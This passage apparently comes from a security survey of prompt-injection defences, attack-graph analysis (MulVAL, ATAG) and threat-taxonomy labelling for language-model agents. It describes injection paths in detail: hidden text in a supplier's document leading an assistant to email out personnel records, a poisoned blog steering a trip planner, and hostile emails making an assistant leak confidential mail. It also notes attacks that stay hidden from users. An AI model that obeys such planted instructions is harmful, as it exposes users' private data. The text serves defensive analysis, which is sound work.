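Zhu and Yang use the riskiest runs from TrajRed's training to guide a defence called TrajGuard. Its language model only gives risk scores from 0 to 1, using the stored attacks as examples, and takes no part in the user's task. TrajGuard is closer to a working defender agent than the fixed rules and filter in NVIDIA's test of AI-Q, though it doesn't choose where to put its checks.

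TrajGuard checks each proposed tool call before the agent makes it, and each piece of outside content before the agent reads it. A score of 0.75 or more stops the run, while a score of at least 0.35 but below 0.75 records a warning and lets it continue. In path A, the content check could stop the hidden instructions when the assistant retrieves the proposal. If that failed, the tool-call check could detect that answering a question about suppliers doesn't require opening a personnel record.

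| Defence | TrajRed's success rate | Average progress score | Normal tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 46.6% | 54.0% |
| Repeating the user's request in the prompt | 31.9% | 41.6% | 42.8% |
| Prompt-injection detector | 6.4% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| TrajGuard | 0.0% | 2.7% | 52.7% |

TrajGuard did almost as well against the other attackers that Zhu and Yang tried. The detector stopped many attacks but cut completed tasks by nearly half. The figures for completed tasks are somewhat uncertain, because another part of the paper gives the unprotected Qwen3-4B agent a completion rate of 30.8%.

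The 0.0% may also not hold against an attacker who knows about TrajGuard. The attackers in this test had trained on an unprotected agent, so they had no practice getting past the checks. A language model does the checking, so an attacker could try to write text that misleads both that model and the agent. A natural next step would be to train TrajRed against the protected agent, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-Red against defenders that were also improving. Blocking a run leaves the user's task unfinished, so an attacker could still disrupt the assistant by planting text that triggers the block.

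### Attack, repair and attack again

An owner who can't retrain the model can still change the code, settings and tools around it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) proposes RvB ("Red Team vs. Blue Team"), a method that makes such changes automatically, in repeated rounds. A red-team agent looks for a way in, a blue-team agent repairs the system, and the red team attacks the repaired version. Liu and colleagues report that this contest makes repairs more likely to succeed.

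Repeated attacks are useful because a first repair is often too narrow. If the blue team closes path A by blocking emails to outside addresses, the red team might get the record out through an image link in the next round, as in the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. After two or three such rounds, the blue team would have good reason to stop blocking exits one at a time and instead prevent the assistant from opening personnel records after it has read a supplier's document. This would stop every version of path A that depends on opening a record.

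A weak attacker limits how much the loop can improve the system. In a separate test of hacking skills, Liu and colleagues found that models often succeeded on the first try but failed to correct their errors or change strategy after a failure. A red team with this weakness might give up after the first repair, and the owner would take its failure as evidence that the system was safe. The loop also needs to rerun old attacks and normal tasks after each change, because a repair can reopen an earlier attack path or break legitimate work. The reviewer agent in EAIR serves a similar purpose.

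### When a larger collection gives a weaker defence

A November 2026 study from three universities (Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang in China and KTH in Sweden) found that training a model on more successful attacks does not always make it more robust. Zorz (2026) describes the experiment in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*. The researchers ran two attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks.

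| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result after retraining, from three new attacks | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

PISmith was the better attacker and collected more attacks than RL-Hammer, but the model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Even 19 hijacked tasks out of 40 may be an improvement over the unprotected model, because the researchers chose test tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against that model.

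A difference of eight tasks could easily be partly due to chance, but the larger collection also did worse in three of the four setups tested. The experiment can't show that size caused the worse results, because the collections came from different tools and differed in more than size.

According to the researchers, this happens because attack tools tend to reuse whatever works. If an agent obeys text saying the user's task is already finished, the tool may use the same trick on hundreds of tasks. Both tools use reinforcement learning to train a model to attack. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents its tool as a way to test defences, and a tool can do that well even if it relies on one trick. Reuse becomes a problem when developers treat each success as a new lesson for the defender.

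Both tools reward variety but measure it by differences in wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, had already reported that attackers learn to exploit such rewards. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer did so by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Adding irrelevant text would also get past MIRROR's check for copies. By the November researchers' own measure, neither collection's coverage grew much after the early part of training.

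Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar case, in which developers added attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite work on jailbreaks in which models became more robust to new attacks when the training data covered more skills. That work kept the amount of data fixed, so it is a better test of variety than the comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer.

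### When more attacks do help

These results don't contradict OpenAI's reported gains from training on very many attacks. GPT-Red trained on many kinds of task and against defenders that learned to block its earlier attacks, so it had to keep finding new ones. With only one defender, it also tended to repeat the same attacks. However, OpenAI's evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are varied comes mainly from inspection and from the trial with nine defenders. A count of techniques would make the results easier to compare with those of the other studies.

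A larger collection is therefore most likely to help when the added attacks use new techniques or appear in new places. Another thousand versions of a trick the model already resists will probably add little, though some may help it recognise the trick in different wording. Place matters as much as technique. Damianakis and Psounis describe how Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results and found that early versions became more likely to follow instructions in text that a user pasted. If the staff assistant used such a model, it might resist instructions in a supplier's proposal when it retrieves the document but follow them when an employee pastes the same text into the chat.

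PIPETTE, the November researchers' own system, groups successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacker more for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Zorz reports that standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its normal tasks after the training, up from 61.86%, so the drop in successful attacks did not come from refusing normal tasks.

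Asking whether an action serves the user won't stop every attack, because some injections disguise the harmful action as part of the task. *SecPO* (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, to resist injections and cut the attack success rate to about a tenth of its previous level. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, but that would hardly deter someone who wanted a valuable record. Many of the remaining attacks presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks from one benchmark, the agent also completed the task, so the user might have seen nothing wrong.

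## How can attack paths be derived from a model of the system?

A system's owner can describe it formally and have a program work out which attacks its design allows before anyone tries them. Training and repair, by contrast, start from an attack someone has already found. The program produces an attack graph, whose nodes are conditions and attack steps. Each route through the graph to a harmful goal is an attack path.

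For two decades, network administrators have had tools that derive attack paths from a model of the system. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) combines a network's layout with its known software flaws to deduce what an attacker could reach. Once it had the data, it could analyse a network of thousands of machines in seconds. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications in which several language-model agents work together.

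### Facts and rules

MulVAL takes as input facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language. A fact states something about the system, for example that a certain agent receives the user's request. A rule gives a conclusion that holds whenever all of the rule's conditions hold.

*An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes one common way to derive attack paths from facts and rules. The program applies every rule whose conditions the facts satisfy, adds the conclusions to its facts, and repeats until it reaches the attacker's goal or can conclude nothing new. It then traces the goal back to the original facts to recover the paths. MulVAL instead starts its search at the goal and works back towards the facts.

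Each node in a MulVAL graph stands for a single condition, which keeps the graph small. A system with 20 yes-or-no conditions needs 20 nodes for them, whereas a graph with one node for every possible system state could need about a million. MulVAL can use the smaller graph because it assumes that attackers never lose anything they have gained. That assumption is reasonable for a stolen password, but an injected instruction may stop working when the conversation ends.

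ATAG's facts specify which agents take the user's request, which agent gives the final answer, what tools each agent has, how the agents pass information to one another and which of them contact outside systems. The facts also identify the language model inside each agent, the attacks known to work on that model and any missing guardrails.

### Deriving the trip-planner path

Gandhi and colleagues' first case is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. The City Selection Agent extracts the destination and dates from the user's request, the Travel Research Agent gathers information from the web, and the Itinerary Generation Agent writes the plan.

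In the attack, the request contains an extra instruction to prefer a certain travel blog. The research agent visits the blog, where hidden text recommends a dangerous place as a good restaurant. That place then ends up in the traveller's itinerary. ATAG derives this path with three rules.

| Conclusion | Facts the rule needs | Earlier conclusion it needs |
|---|---|---|
| City Selection is vulnerable to prompt injection | It takes the user's request, its model has a known weakness to injected links, and nothing cleans its input | None |
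| Travel Research is vulnerable to excessive agency (doing more than its task requires) | It receives City Selection's output, can reach the internet, and its model has a known weakness to harmful outside contact | Prompt injection at City Selection |
| Itinerary Generation is vulnerable to misinformation | It receives Travel Research's output, gives the final answer, and its model has a known weakness to harmful retrieved content | Excessive agency at Travel Research |

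Deleting any one of these facts breaks the path, so a developer can test a proposed fix on the model before building it. However, the test shows only whether the path still exists. If the developer represents a filter on the first agent by deleting the fact that nothing cleans its input, the path disappears from the graph even if the filter stops only half of the attacks.

Datalog also matches names exactly. The published facts for the trip planner use two spellings of the itinerary agent's name, probably to save space, so running them as written would produce no path.

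The derivation leaves out how the attack begins. The traveller is the victim, so someone else must have put the instruction into the traveller's request, but Gandhi and colleagues don't explain how. Traditional MulVAL graphs usually start with a fact about the attacker's location, such as the internet. Without one, ATAG treats an attack that anyone could start the same as one that first requires control of the user's computer.

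### The vulnerability database

For ordinary software, MulVAL can use public catalogues of known flaws. Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent for language models, so they started the LLM vulnerability database (LVD). At publication, it had 44 records on 37 model versions, taken from three papers and their own attacks.

Each record covers one attack procedure and technique on one model version. It lists the tools the model had, the kind of harm, the severity, labels from two threat taxonomies and, where known, the attack success rate (ASR). One sample record covers Phantom, an attack that plants a single file in a RAG system's document store. The model is Llama 3 Instruct 8B, the ASR is 64% and the severity is 4.0 out of 10.

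The database averages little more than one record per model version, so it must be missing many known attacks. An application built on a model outside the database would have no vulnerability facts, so ATAG would find no paths through it, which a user could mistake for evidence of safety.

### Listing and scoring the paths

To list the attack paths, ATAG starts a path at each rule that needs no earlier conclusion. It then extends each path with a rule that uses the path's last conclusion, making a copy of the path for each rule if there are several. A path is complete when no rule uses its last conclusion.

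The program calculates scores as it goes. For a step *s* and a goal *g*, the rule is

*R*(*s*) = product of the scores of the step's preconditions,

*R*(*g*) = max over steps *s* leading to *g* of [ *w*(*s*) × *R*(*s*) ].

Here, any conclusion along a path can be a goal. Only two kinds of precondition affect a goal's score. A known attack's score is its ASR, and an earlier goal keeps the score it has already received. The weight *w*(*s*) comes from a file that accompanies the rules. ATAG gives each path the score of its final goal and sorts the paths by that score.

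The next table applies this to the trip planner, with invented success rates and every weight set to 1.

| Goal | Invented success rate | Score of the earlier goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection at City Selection | 0.60 | None needed | 0.60 |
| Excessive agency at Travel Research | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Misinformation at Itinerary Generation | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Suppose the research agent might also find the blog through an ordinary web search, a route with a score of 0.20. ATAG uses the higher of the two routes' scores, 0.30, so the final score is still 0.24. If the developers then block the injected request, ATAG uses the second route's score, and the final score falls only to 0.16, not to zero as an owner who looked only at the first route would expect.

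Taking the maximum also understates the danger from an attacker who can try both routes. If the two routes succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 0.44, and the final score would be 0.35.

### When one attack needs several conditions

Gandhi and colleagues' second case is an assistant that answers email. An orchestrator agent assigns the work, a fetcher collects messages, a categoriser and a prioritiser sort them, and a drafter writes and sends replies. The attacker can only send emails. One hostile email made the categoriser include its own instructions in its output, which the drafter sent back to the attacker. A second email made the drafter search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with details from them.

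In ATAG's rules, this final leak requires three earlier conclusions: the orchestrator is vulnerable to injection, an agent can miscategorise the email, and the drafter can leak instructions. The listing algorithm follows one chain at a time, so from these rules it would produce four chains that end in the same leak with the same score. An owner might mistake them for four separate attacks, but the rules describe a single attack that needs all of their steps.

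The scoring rule also counts the early steps more than once. The orchestrator's score is already included in the scores for miscategorisation and leaked instructions, and the final step multiplies all three. The attack has six distinct steps, but the product contains ten success rates. If every rate were 0.8, the score would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, whereas counting each step once would give about 0.26. Gandhi and colleagues report no path scores, so readers can't check whether their software corrects for this.

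The rules also start the attack in the wrong place. They allow the fetcher to collect a hostile email only if there is a weakness in how the orchestrator handles the user's request. Filtering that request would therefore remove the path from the graph, even though the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the request.

### Is multiplication the right way to combine steps?

Multiplying success rates gives the correct result if testers measure each rate in runs where all the earlier steps worked. The LVD takes its rates from separate experiments, so multiplying them assumes that success at one step doesn't change the probability of success at the next.

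*An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2011) found that this assumption could fail badly on computer networks. If an attack works 60% of the time, multiplying the probabilities of two uses as if they were independent gives a 36% chance that both succeed. But an attacker who has just exploited a flaw on one machine will almost certainly be able to exploit the same flaw on the next, so the true chance is close to 60%. Both of ATAG's applications may have the same problem, because every agent in them runs GPT-4o-mini, so wording that misleads one agent may well mislead another.

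Correlation also matters when an attacker has several ways in. Zhang, Ou and colleagues scored one server with 67 vulnerabilities in four programs at 0.99, and another with four vulnerabilities in two programs at 0.89. Their system administrator thought the gap was too small, because an attacker who doesn't know a program gains little if it has ten vulnerabilities instead of one. Grouping the vulnerabilities by program changed the scores to 0.98 and 0.73.

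If nothing is known about how the steps are related, the chance that all of them succeed can be as high as the chance of the least likely step. For the invented trip-planner rates, that upper limit is 0.50, about twice the product of the rates. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate such limits for Datalog derivations in general. Their monitor blocks a tool call if the highest possible risk of breaking a security policy exceeds a set threshold. They warn that methods which assume independence can severely underestimate risk when an agent chains tools. Their limits assume that an attacker can't change how often the detectors fail, which is hard to guarantee when the attacker writes the text being checked.

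*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes a similar objection to attack graphs and adds that they become unwieldy at scale. It instead uses Bayesian networks to combine estimates, which allow for correlation by letting the probability of one event depend on others. But these networks require more probabilities, few of which anyone has measured for language-model applications.

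Some experimental evidence supports a penalty for length. *SynChain* (2026) reports that attacks on agents that operate computers succeeded about 98% of the time with a single step, but that the success rate fell sharply beyond three steps. In longer chains, the hostile instruction was often lost between steps.

How far an attack spreads also depends on how the hostile text travels. *AgentWorm* (2026) measured attacks that spread from agent to agent for up to five hops. When each agent rewrote the text, its wording weakened. The success rate was 74% per hop, and chains averaged three hops. When the text travelled unchanged in a file or behind a link, chains averaged more than four hops. A fair risk score would therefore be reduced more for a rewritten message than for a copied file, which ATAG could do through its rule weights.

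### Do success rates carry over?

Even a correct formula needs success rates that fit the application. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models, so using another model's rate could make one step's score wrong by a factor of 17. The LVD partly addresses this problem by recording the model version.

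An injection's success rate also depends on the task. *INFUSE* (2026) tested injections on 40 tasks and found an average success rate of 19.6%, but 51.6% on a technical-writing task. Even a record for the right model may therefore give the wrong rate for a particular agent.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, the model that ATAG's agents use. In 20 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini carried out the injected action 12 times when the first tool result contained the injection, four times when the second did and twice when the third did. At each of the second and third positions, the agent finished before it reached the injected text in 13 of the 20 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the injected action. The study is small, but it shows that a single success rate for injections against GPT-4o-mini can combine how often the agent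 reads the injected text with how often it obeys.

Some records have no attack success rate (ASR). Gandhi and colleagues list their own attack on the email assistant's instructions with a severity of 6.5 and an ASR of "NA". To score a path that uses that attack, someone would have to measure or guess the rate.

### Likelihood without impact

The database records severity, but ATAG's rules do not use it, and it affects the path score only if someone builds it into the weights. A likely but minor leak could therefore rank above the misinformation path, even though sending a traveller somewhere dangerous is far worse.

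ATAG does include impact in a separate score for each agent, which multiplies the agent's success rate by its number of connections to other agents. A count from the published model of the email assistant gives the orchestrator and the categoriser four connections each and the drafter three. All three run the same language model, so if the success rate is the same for each, the drafter ranks below the other two. Yet the drafter is the agent that can search the mailbox and send what it finds to an outsider. Connections between agents may show how far an attack could spread, but they are a poor measure of the harm it could do at the agents it reaches.

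### What the case studies and an older exercise tested

Gandhi and colleagues carried out both attacks and then showed that ATAG's graphs contained them, so the facts and rules can represent attacks that pass through several agents. But the team wrote the rules for these two scenarios, so we would expect the graphs to contain them. The case studies don't test whether ATAG finds paths the team didn't already know, or whether higher-scoring paths succeed more often. Gandhi and colleagues leave larger applications for future work.

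MulVAL performed poorly when tested against real attackers. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared its predictions with a two-day exercise in which two teams of Swedish security specialists attacked 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations.

| MulVAL's prediction for full control | Machines | Attackers gained full control |
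|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The attackers did not compromise 74 machines that MulVAL had marked as vulnerable, but this is weak evidence against it because they might have succeeded with more time. MulVAL was clearly wrong about the 34 successful attacks it had ruled out. In all 34 cases, the vulnerability scanner that supplied its facts had missed the flaw the attackers used. After Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL still got 27 of the 34 wrong because its rules treated network attacks as giving only limited control of a machine. With that assumption also corrected, the graph included all 40 successful attacks.

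ATAG could go wrong in both ways. The LVD, which replaces the scanner, is far from complete, and the mistaken condition in the email assistant's rules is the same kind of error as MulVAL's assumption about control. In the exercise, MulVAL also listed 495,360 paths through the eight networks, which shows why ranking matters.

Writing the rules by hand limits how quickly such a tool can keep up with new attacks. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) has language models write MulVAL rules and gives the resulting paths to an attacker agent. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* extracts rules from reports of past attacks. Both could cover new techniques sooner, but a wrong rule, like a missing one, can cause the tool to miss a real path.

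### The causal threat graph and measures from traces

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a review of ways to attack AI agents, uses a simpler graph called a causal threat graph. Its nodes are stages of the system, such as a web page, the model and a tool. Each arrow shows how one compromised stage can affect the next, and is labelled with the attacker's technique and any condition it needs. Defences are marked on the arrows they could block, much as attack-defence trees attach them to steps. An analyst can sketch such a graph in an afternoon, but has no rules for finding paths they missed.

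The review describes five common paths: a direct prompt that misuses a tool, outside content that misuses a tool, one tool that enables the misuse of another, a poisoned index that affects later answers, and one agent that misleads the next. Path A through the staff assistant combines a poisoned index with outside content that misuses a tool, while path C uses only a poisoned index.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also define eight measures. Testers can calculate one from the graph and most of the others from traces of the agent's runs.

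| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action rate (UAR) | Share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks policy |
| Policy adherence rate (PAR) | Share of all the agent's actions that comply with policy |
| Privilege-escalation distance (PED) | Fewest arrows from any untrusted input to any privileged action |
| Time to contain (TTC) | Time from the start of an incident until someone or something stops it |
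| Patch half-life (PHL) | Time until half of the deployments with a disclosed flaw have a fix |
| Retrieval risk score (RRS) | Average risk of the retrieved documents, weighted by how much the answer relies on each |
| Out-of-role action rate (OORAR) | Share of actions outside what the agent's role allows |
| Cost-exploit susceptibility (CES) | Expected bill that an attacker can run up in a set period |

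UAR and PAR can give very different impressions of the same test. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in 100 scenarios and breaks policy once in each of ten scenarios, its UAR is 10% and its PAR is 99%. An agent can raise its PAR by taking many harmless actions, so UAR is the safer measure when one bad action can cause serious harm.

The retrieval score depends heavily on its weights. Suppose the staff assistant retrieves five passages, one with a risk of 0.9 and four with a risk of 0.1. With equal weights the score is 0.26, which might not trigger a review. If 80% of the answer relies on the risky passage, the score is 0.74. Testers therefore need a good estimate of which passages the model used.

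One advantage of PED is that an owner can calculate it before running anything. In the staff assistant, a question can reach the personnel files by following two arrows, through the model and then the search tool. A supplier's proposal needs three to reach the email tool, through the index and the model. The PED is therefore 2, and closing path A would leave it unchanged. By default every arrow counts the same, so an arrow with a strict permission check adds as much distance as one with no check. Similarly, ATAG would rank the shortest of several simple chains first if all their steps had equal success rates and weights.

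Traces avoid the problem of combining steps because testers can run a whole path many times, count the harmful outcomes and measure its success rate directly, without assuming that the steps are independent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend resetting the system between runs, using a separate judge and having people check 10% to 20% of the labels. However, attacks that rarely succeed need many runs. If an attack fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3%.

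An owner can use a graph to choose which attack paths to run, and traces to measure how often those paths succeed. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) combines the two in Agent-BOM, a graph that links an agent's components and permissions to traces of what it did. In a test on a real agent system, Agent-BOM accurately reconstructed complex attacks from those traces. It can show an owner which permissions an attack used, but only after the attack has happened, in a test or for real, and left a trace.

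## How are attack paths mapped to threat taxonomies?

An attack graph or trace describes a path in terms of one particular system. The system's owner also needs shared names to look up known fixes, compare tests or report to an auditor, and published threat taxonomies supply them. For instance, ATAG's database gives each attack record labels from OWASP and MITRE ATLAS. Labels from different taxonomies aren't interchangeable, because the main taxonomies classify different things.

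### What each taxonomy classifies

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on application security, maintains two of the lists. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications names kinds of risk, such as prompt injection, and the current edition was released on August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, covers systems in which a model uses tools, keeps memories between sessions and triggers events elsewhere.

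Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) applies the LLM list when the model is a component of an application and the agentic list when the model is an actor. The staff assistant is a component when it answers a question about leave and an actor when it sends an email, so its owner needs both lists.

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains the other two taxonomies, ATLAS and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). ATLAS classifies what attackers do to AI systems. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out, and its techniques are ways to achieve those aims. CWE classifies flaws in software, such as a missing permission check, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

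When the staff assistant obeys hidden instructions in a supplier's proposal, the attack falls under LLM01, Prompt Injection, in OWASP's LLM list. It also falls under ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, in OWASP's agentic list and AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection, in ATLAS. A personal website, *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, groups these three labels together. The corresponding software flaw is CWE-1427, which covers programs that put outside text into a prompt without making it safe.

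The next table gives the 2026 LLM list in order, with the label each risk had in 2025.

| 2026 label | Risk | 2025 label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | LLM01 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | Confidential data that reaches an unauthorised channel |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | LLM06 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
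| LLM04 | Supply Chain | LLM03 | Compromised models, data or tools from outside |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | Harmful data planted in training, tuning or retrieval |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, disrupts the service or lets someone copy the model |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | LLM09 | False or unsupported output that a person or program may rely on |
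| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07 | Leaks of standing instructions, tool descriptions and other hidden parts of the prompt |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | Flaws in similarity search, including searches that ignore permissions |
| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | Model output that other software uses without checking it |

Only the top two risks kept their numbers from the 2025 edition. LLM06, for example, meant Excessive Agency in that edition but now means Unbounded Consumption. Respan (2026), a company that sells red-teaming software, therefore recommends recording the edition with every label.

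### Labels for paths A, B and C

The table gives one reasonable set of labels for the three paths through the staff assistant.

| Step | OWASP LLM list (2026) | OWASP agentic list | ATLAS technique | CWE flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. The software indexes a supplier's proposal without review | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning | CWE-345 Insufficient check of data authenticity |
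| A2. The model follows the hidden instructions | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | AML.T0051.001 Indirect prompt injection | CWE-1427 Unsafe input in a prompt |
| A3. The assistant opens a private record | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | AML.T0053 Use of an agent's tool | CWE-862 Missing authorisation |
| A4. The assistant emails the record out | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure, LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | AML.T0086 Exfiltration through an agent's tool | CWE-200 Exposure of sensitive information |
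| B1. The search ignores who is asking | LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | None, because this is a flaw and not an attacker's action | CWE-862 Missing authorisation |
| B2. The assistant summarises a colleague's file | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | AML.T0057 LLM Data Leakage | CWE-200 Exposure of sensitive information |
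| C1. Someone adds a false leave policy | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning | CWE-345 Insufficient check of data authenticity |
| C2. The assistant repeats the false policy | LLM07 Misinformation | No close match | AML.T0048 External Harms | None, because the model is working as designed |

Path A needs several labels because each step has a different cause and a different fix. If the tester reported it only as prompt injection, a developer might add a filter for hidden instructions but leave the email tool and the assistant's broad access unchanged. "Sensitive information disclosure" alone would describe the harm but not its cause. Even the full set of labels doesn't show that the steps must happen in this order, so the owner still needs the path record.

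Attack paths that share a label can sometimes be addressed by the same fix. Paths A and C both start with a document that nobody has checked, so reviewing supplier proposals would hinder both, though it wouldn't stop a staff member from planting a false policy. Paths A and B both involve a missing permission check. Adding one would block path B, but path A would still work whenever the employee asking about suppliers was allowed to open the record.

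Some of these labels are debatable. Another analyst could label step B1 Excessive Agency because the assistant's account has far more access than it needs.

### Labels that occur together

Published vulnerabilities show a similar overlap. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub Security Advisories, which are public notices of flaws in open-source software. The advisories date from January 2025 to January 2026 and contain terms related to language models. The researchers removed those for unrelated software, leaving 260, and randomly sampled 100. Two people independently labelled each sampled advisory using OWASP's 2025 list.

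| Risk | Advisories with this label |
|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 |
| Excessive Agency | 20 |
| Prompt Injection | 18 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 17 |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 |

Of the 100 advisories, 37 had more than one label. Ten combined Prompt Injection with Improper Output Handling, ten combined it with Excessive Agency, and seven had all three. In one example with all three labels, the attacker's text influenced the details of a tool call, the software failed to check those details, and a tool that could run commands carried them out. Path A has a similar structure but ends with an email tool instead of a command.

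The count for Supply Chain is high partly because GitHub advisories mostly describe flaws in packages that other developers build on, so a company shouldn't expect 44% of its own assistant's problems to fall in this category. Some vulnerabilities also fit none of the ten categories. The published counts add up to 136 labels, which is too few to cover all the advisories unless at least eight were labeled "miscellaneous".

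Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of code flaw specific to language models. The most common CWE labels across all 295 advisories were code injection (24 cases), command injection (22) and the unsafe loading of stored data (22), all flaws that programmers have known how to prevent for years.

The OWASP label adds how an attacker reaches the flaw. For example, one advisory concerned spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to text-processing software. Its CWE label correctly covered the attacker's ability to run code, but not the prompt template through which the attack came. Programmers need the CWE label to repair the code, while system designers need the OWASP label to see what else the prompt can reach.

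### How OWASP set the 2026 order

Before 2026, OWASP ranked the risks by a vote among practitioners. It now combines the vote with a record of incidents. Invicti and Respan report that the vote counts for three quarters of the ranking in the 2026 document and the incidents for one quarter. OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify.

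OWASP mentions "thousands of real-world incidents" in its announcement but gives neither the exact number nor the weights. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, gave ReversingLabs the same two incident counts and said the project had built classifiers to read and sort the records. The ranking therefore depends partly on automatic labelling.

Excessive Agency ranked similarly in the vote and the incident record, and it rose from sixth place to third. The two rankings differed most on Misinformation, which voters placed near the bottom but which was near the top in the incident record. It rose from ninth to seventh.

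Voters ranked prompt injection first, but by the number of incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that the count understates the risk because companies already spend heavily to prevent it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the OWASP document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

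The explanation is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because there would be few records whether defenders usually stop such attacks or criminals rarely try them. To tell which is true, OWASP would need to know how many attacks people attempt. EchoLeak and ReLeak, which have no known victims, are consistent with either explanation.

The low count could also reflect how people classify incidents. In the sample that Shifat and colleagues labelled, at least 13 of the 18 prompt-injection advisories also had a label for Excessive Agency or Improper Output Handling. If each advisory had received only one label, many of the 18 might have ended up in another category.

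The choice of database also affects how prominent each risk appears. None of the 100 GitHub advisories had the label Misinformation, probably because developers would not announce a false answer as a flaw in their package. But Misinformation ranked near the top in OWASP's incident record, which included a database of AI harms.

### Why the order of risks can't rank paths

In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity argues that the new position of Excessive Agency "tells enterprises where to start". That is sensible advice for a company that hasn't yet tested its own system. Once the company has found specific attack paths, it has better information than OWASP's ranking, which was made for every kind of application.

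Suppose the owner of the staff assistant ranked each path by its highest-placed label. Path A would come first because it includes prompt injection, path B second because it includes disclosure, and path C third because its highest label is poisoning. The order would stay the same if the company closed the supplier form, even though outsiders could then no longer start path A. It would also stay the same whether the false document in path C concerned parental leave or a supplier's bank account.

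This method would also favour long paths, because each extra step could add a high-ranked label even if it makes the attack harder to complete. Severity scores rate individual flaws in more detail, but the path still needs its own assessment.

### Filtering risks by deployment

A catalogue designed for RAG can at least set aside risks that don't apply to a particular system. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) presents one built from 43 publications, with 38 attacks, 12 CWE flaws, 41 risks and 72 possible defences. The meta-model, a set of rules for connecting these entries, requires every attack to have an entry point into the system, a flaw it exploits and a risk it creates. Every risk must affect confidentiality, integrity or availability.

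The table shows four of these chains.

| Attack | Where it enters | CWE flaw | What it harms | Defences in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document poisoning | Document intake | CWE-345 | Integrity of the document store | 11 |
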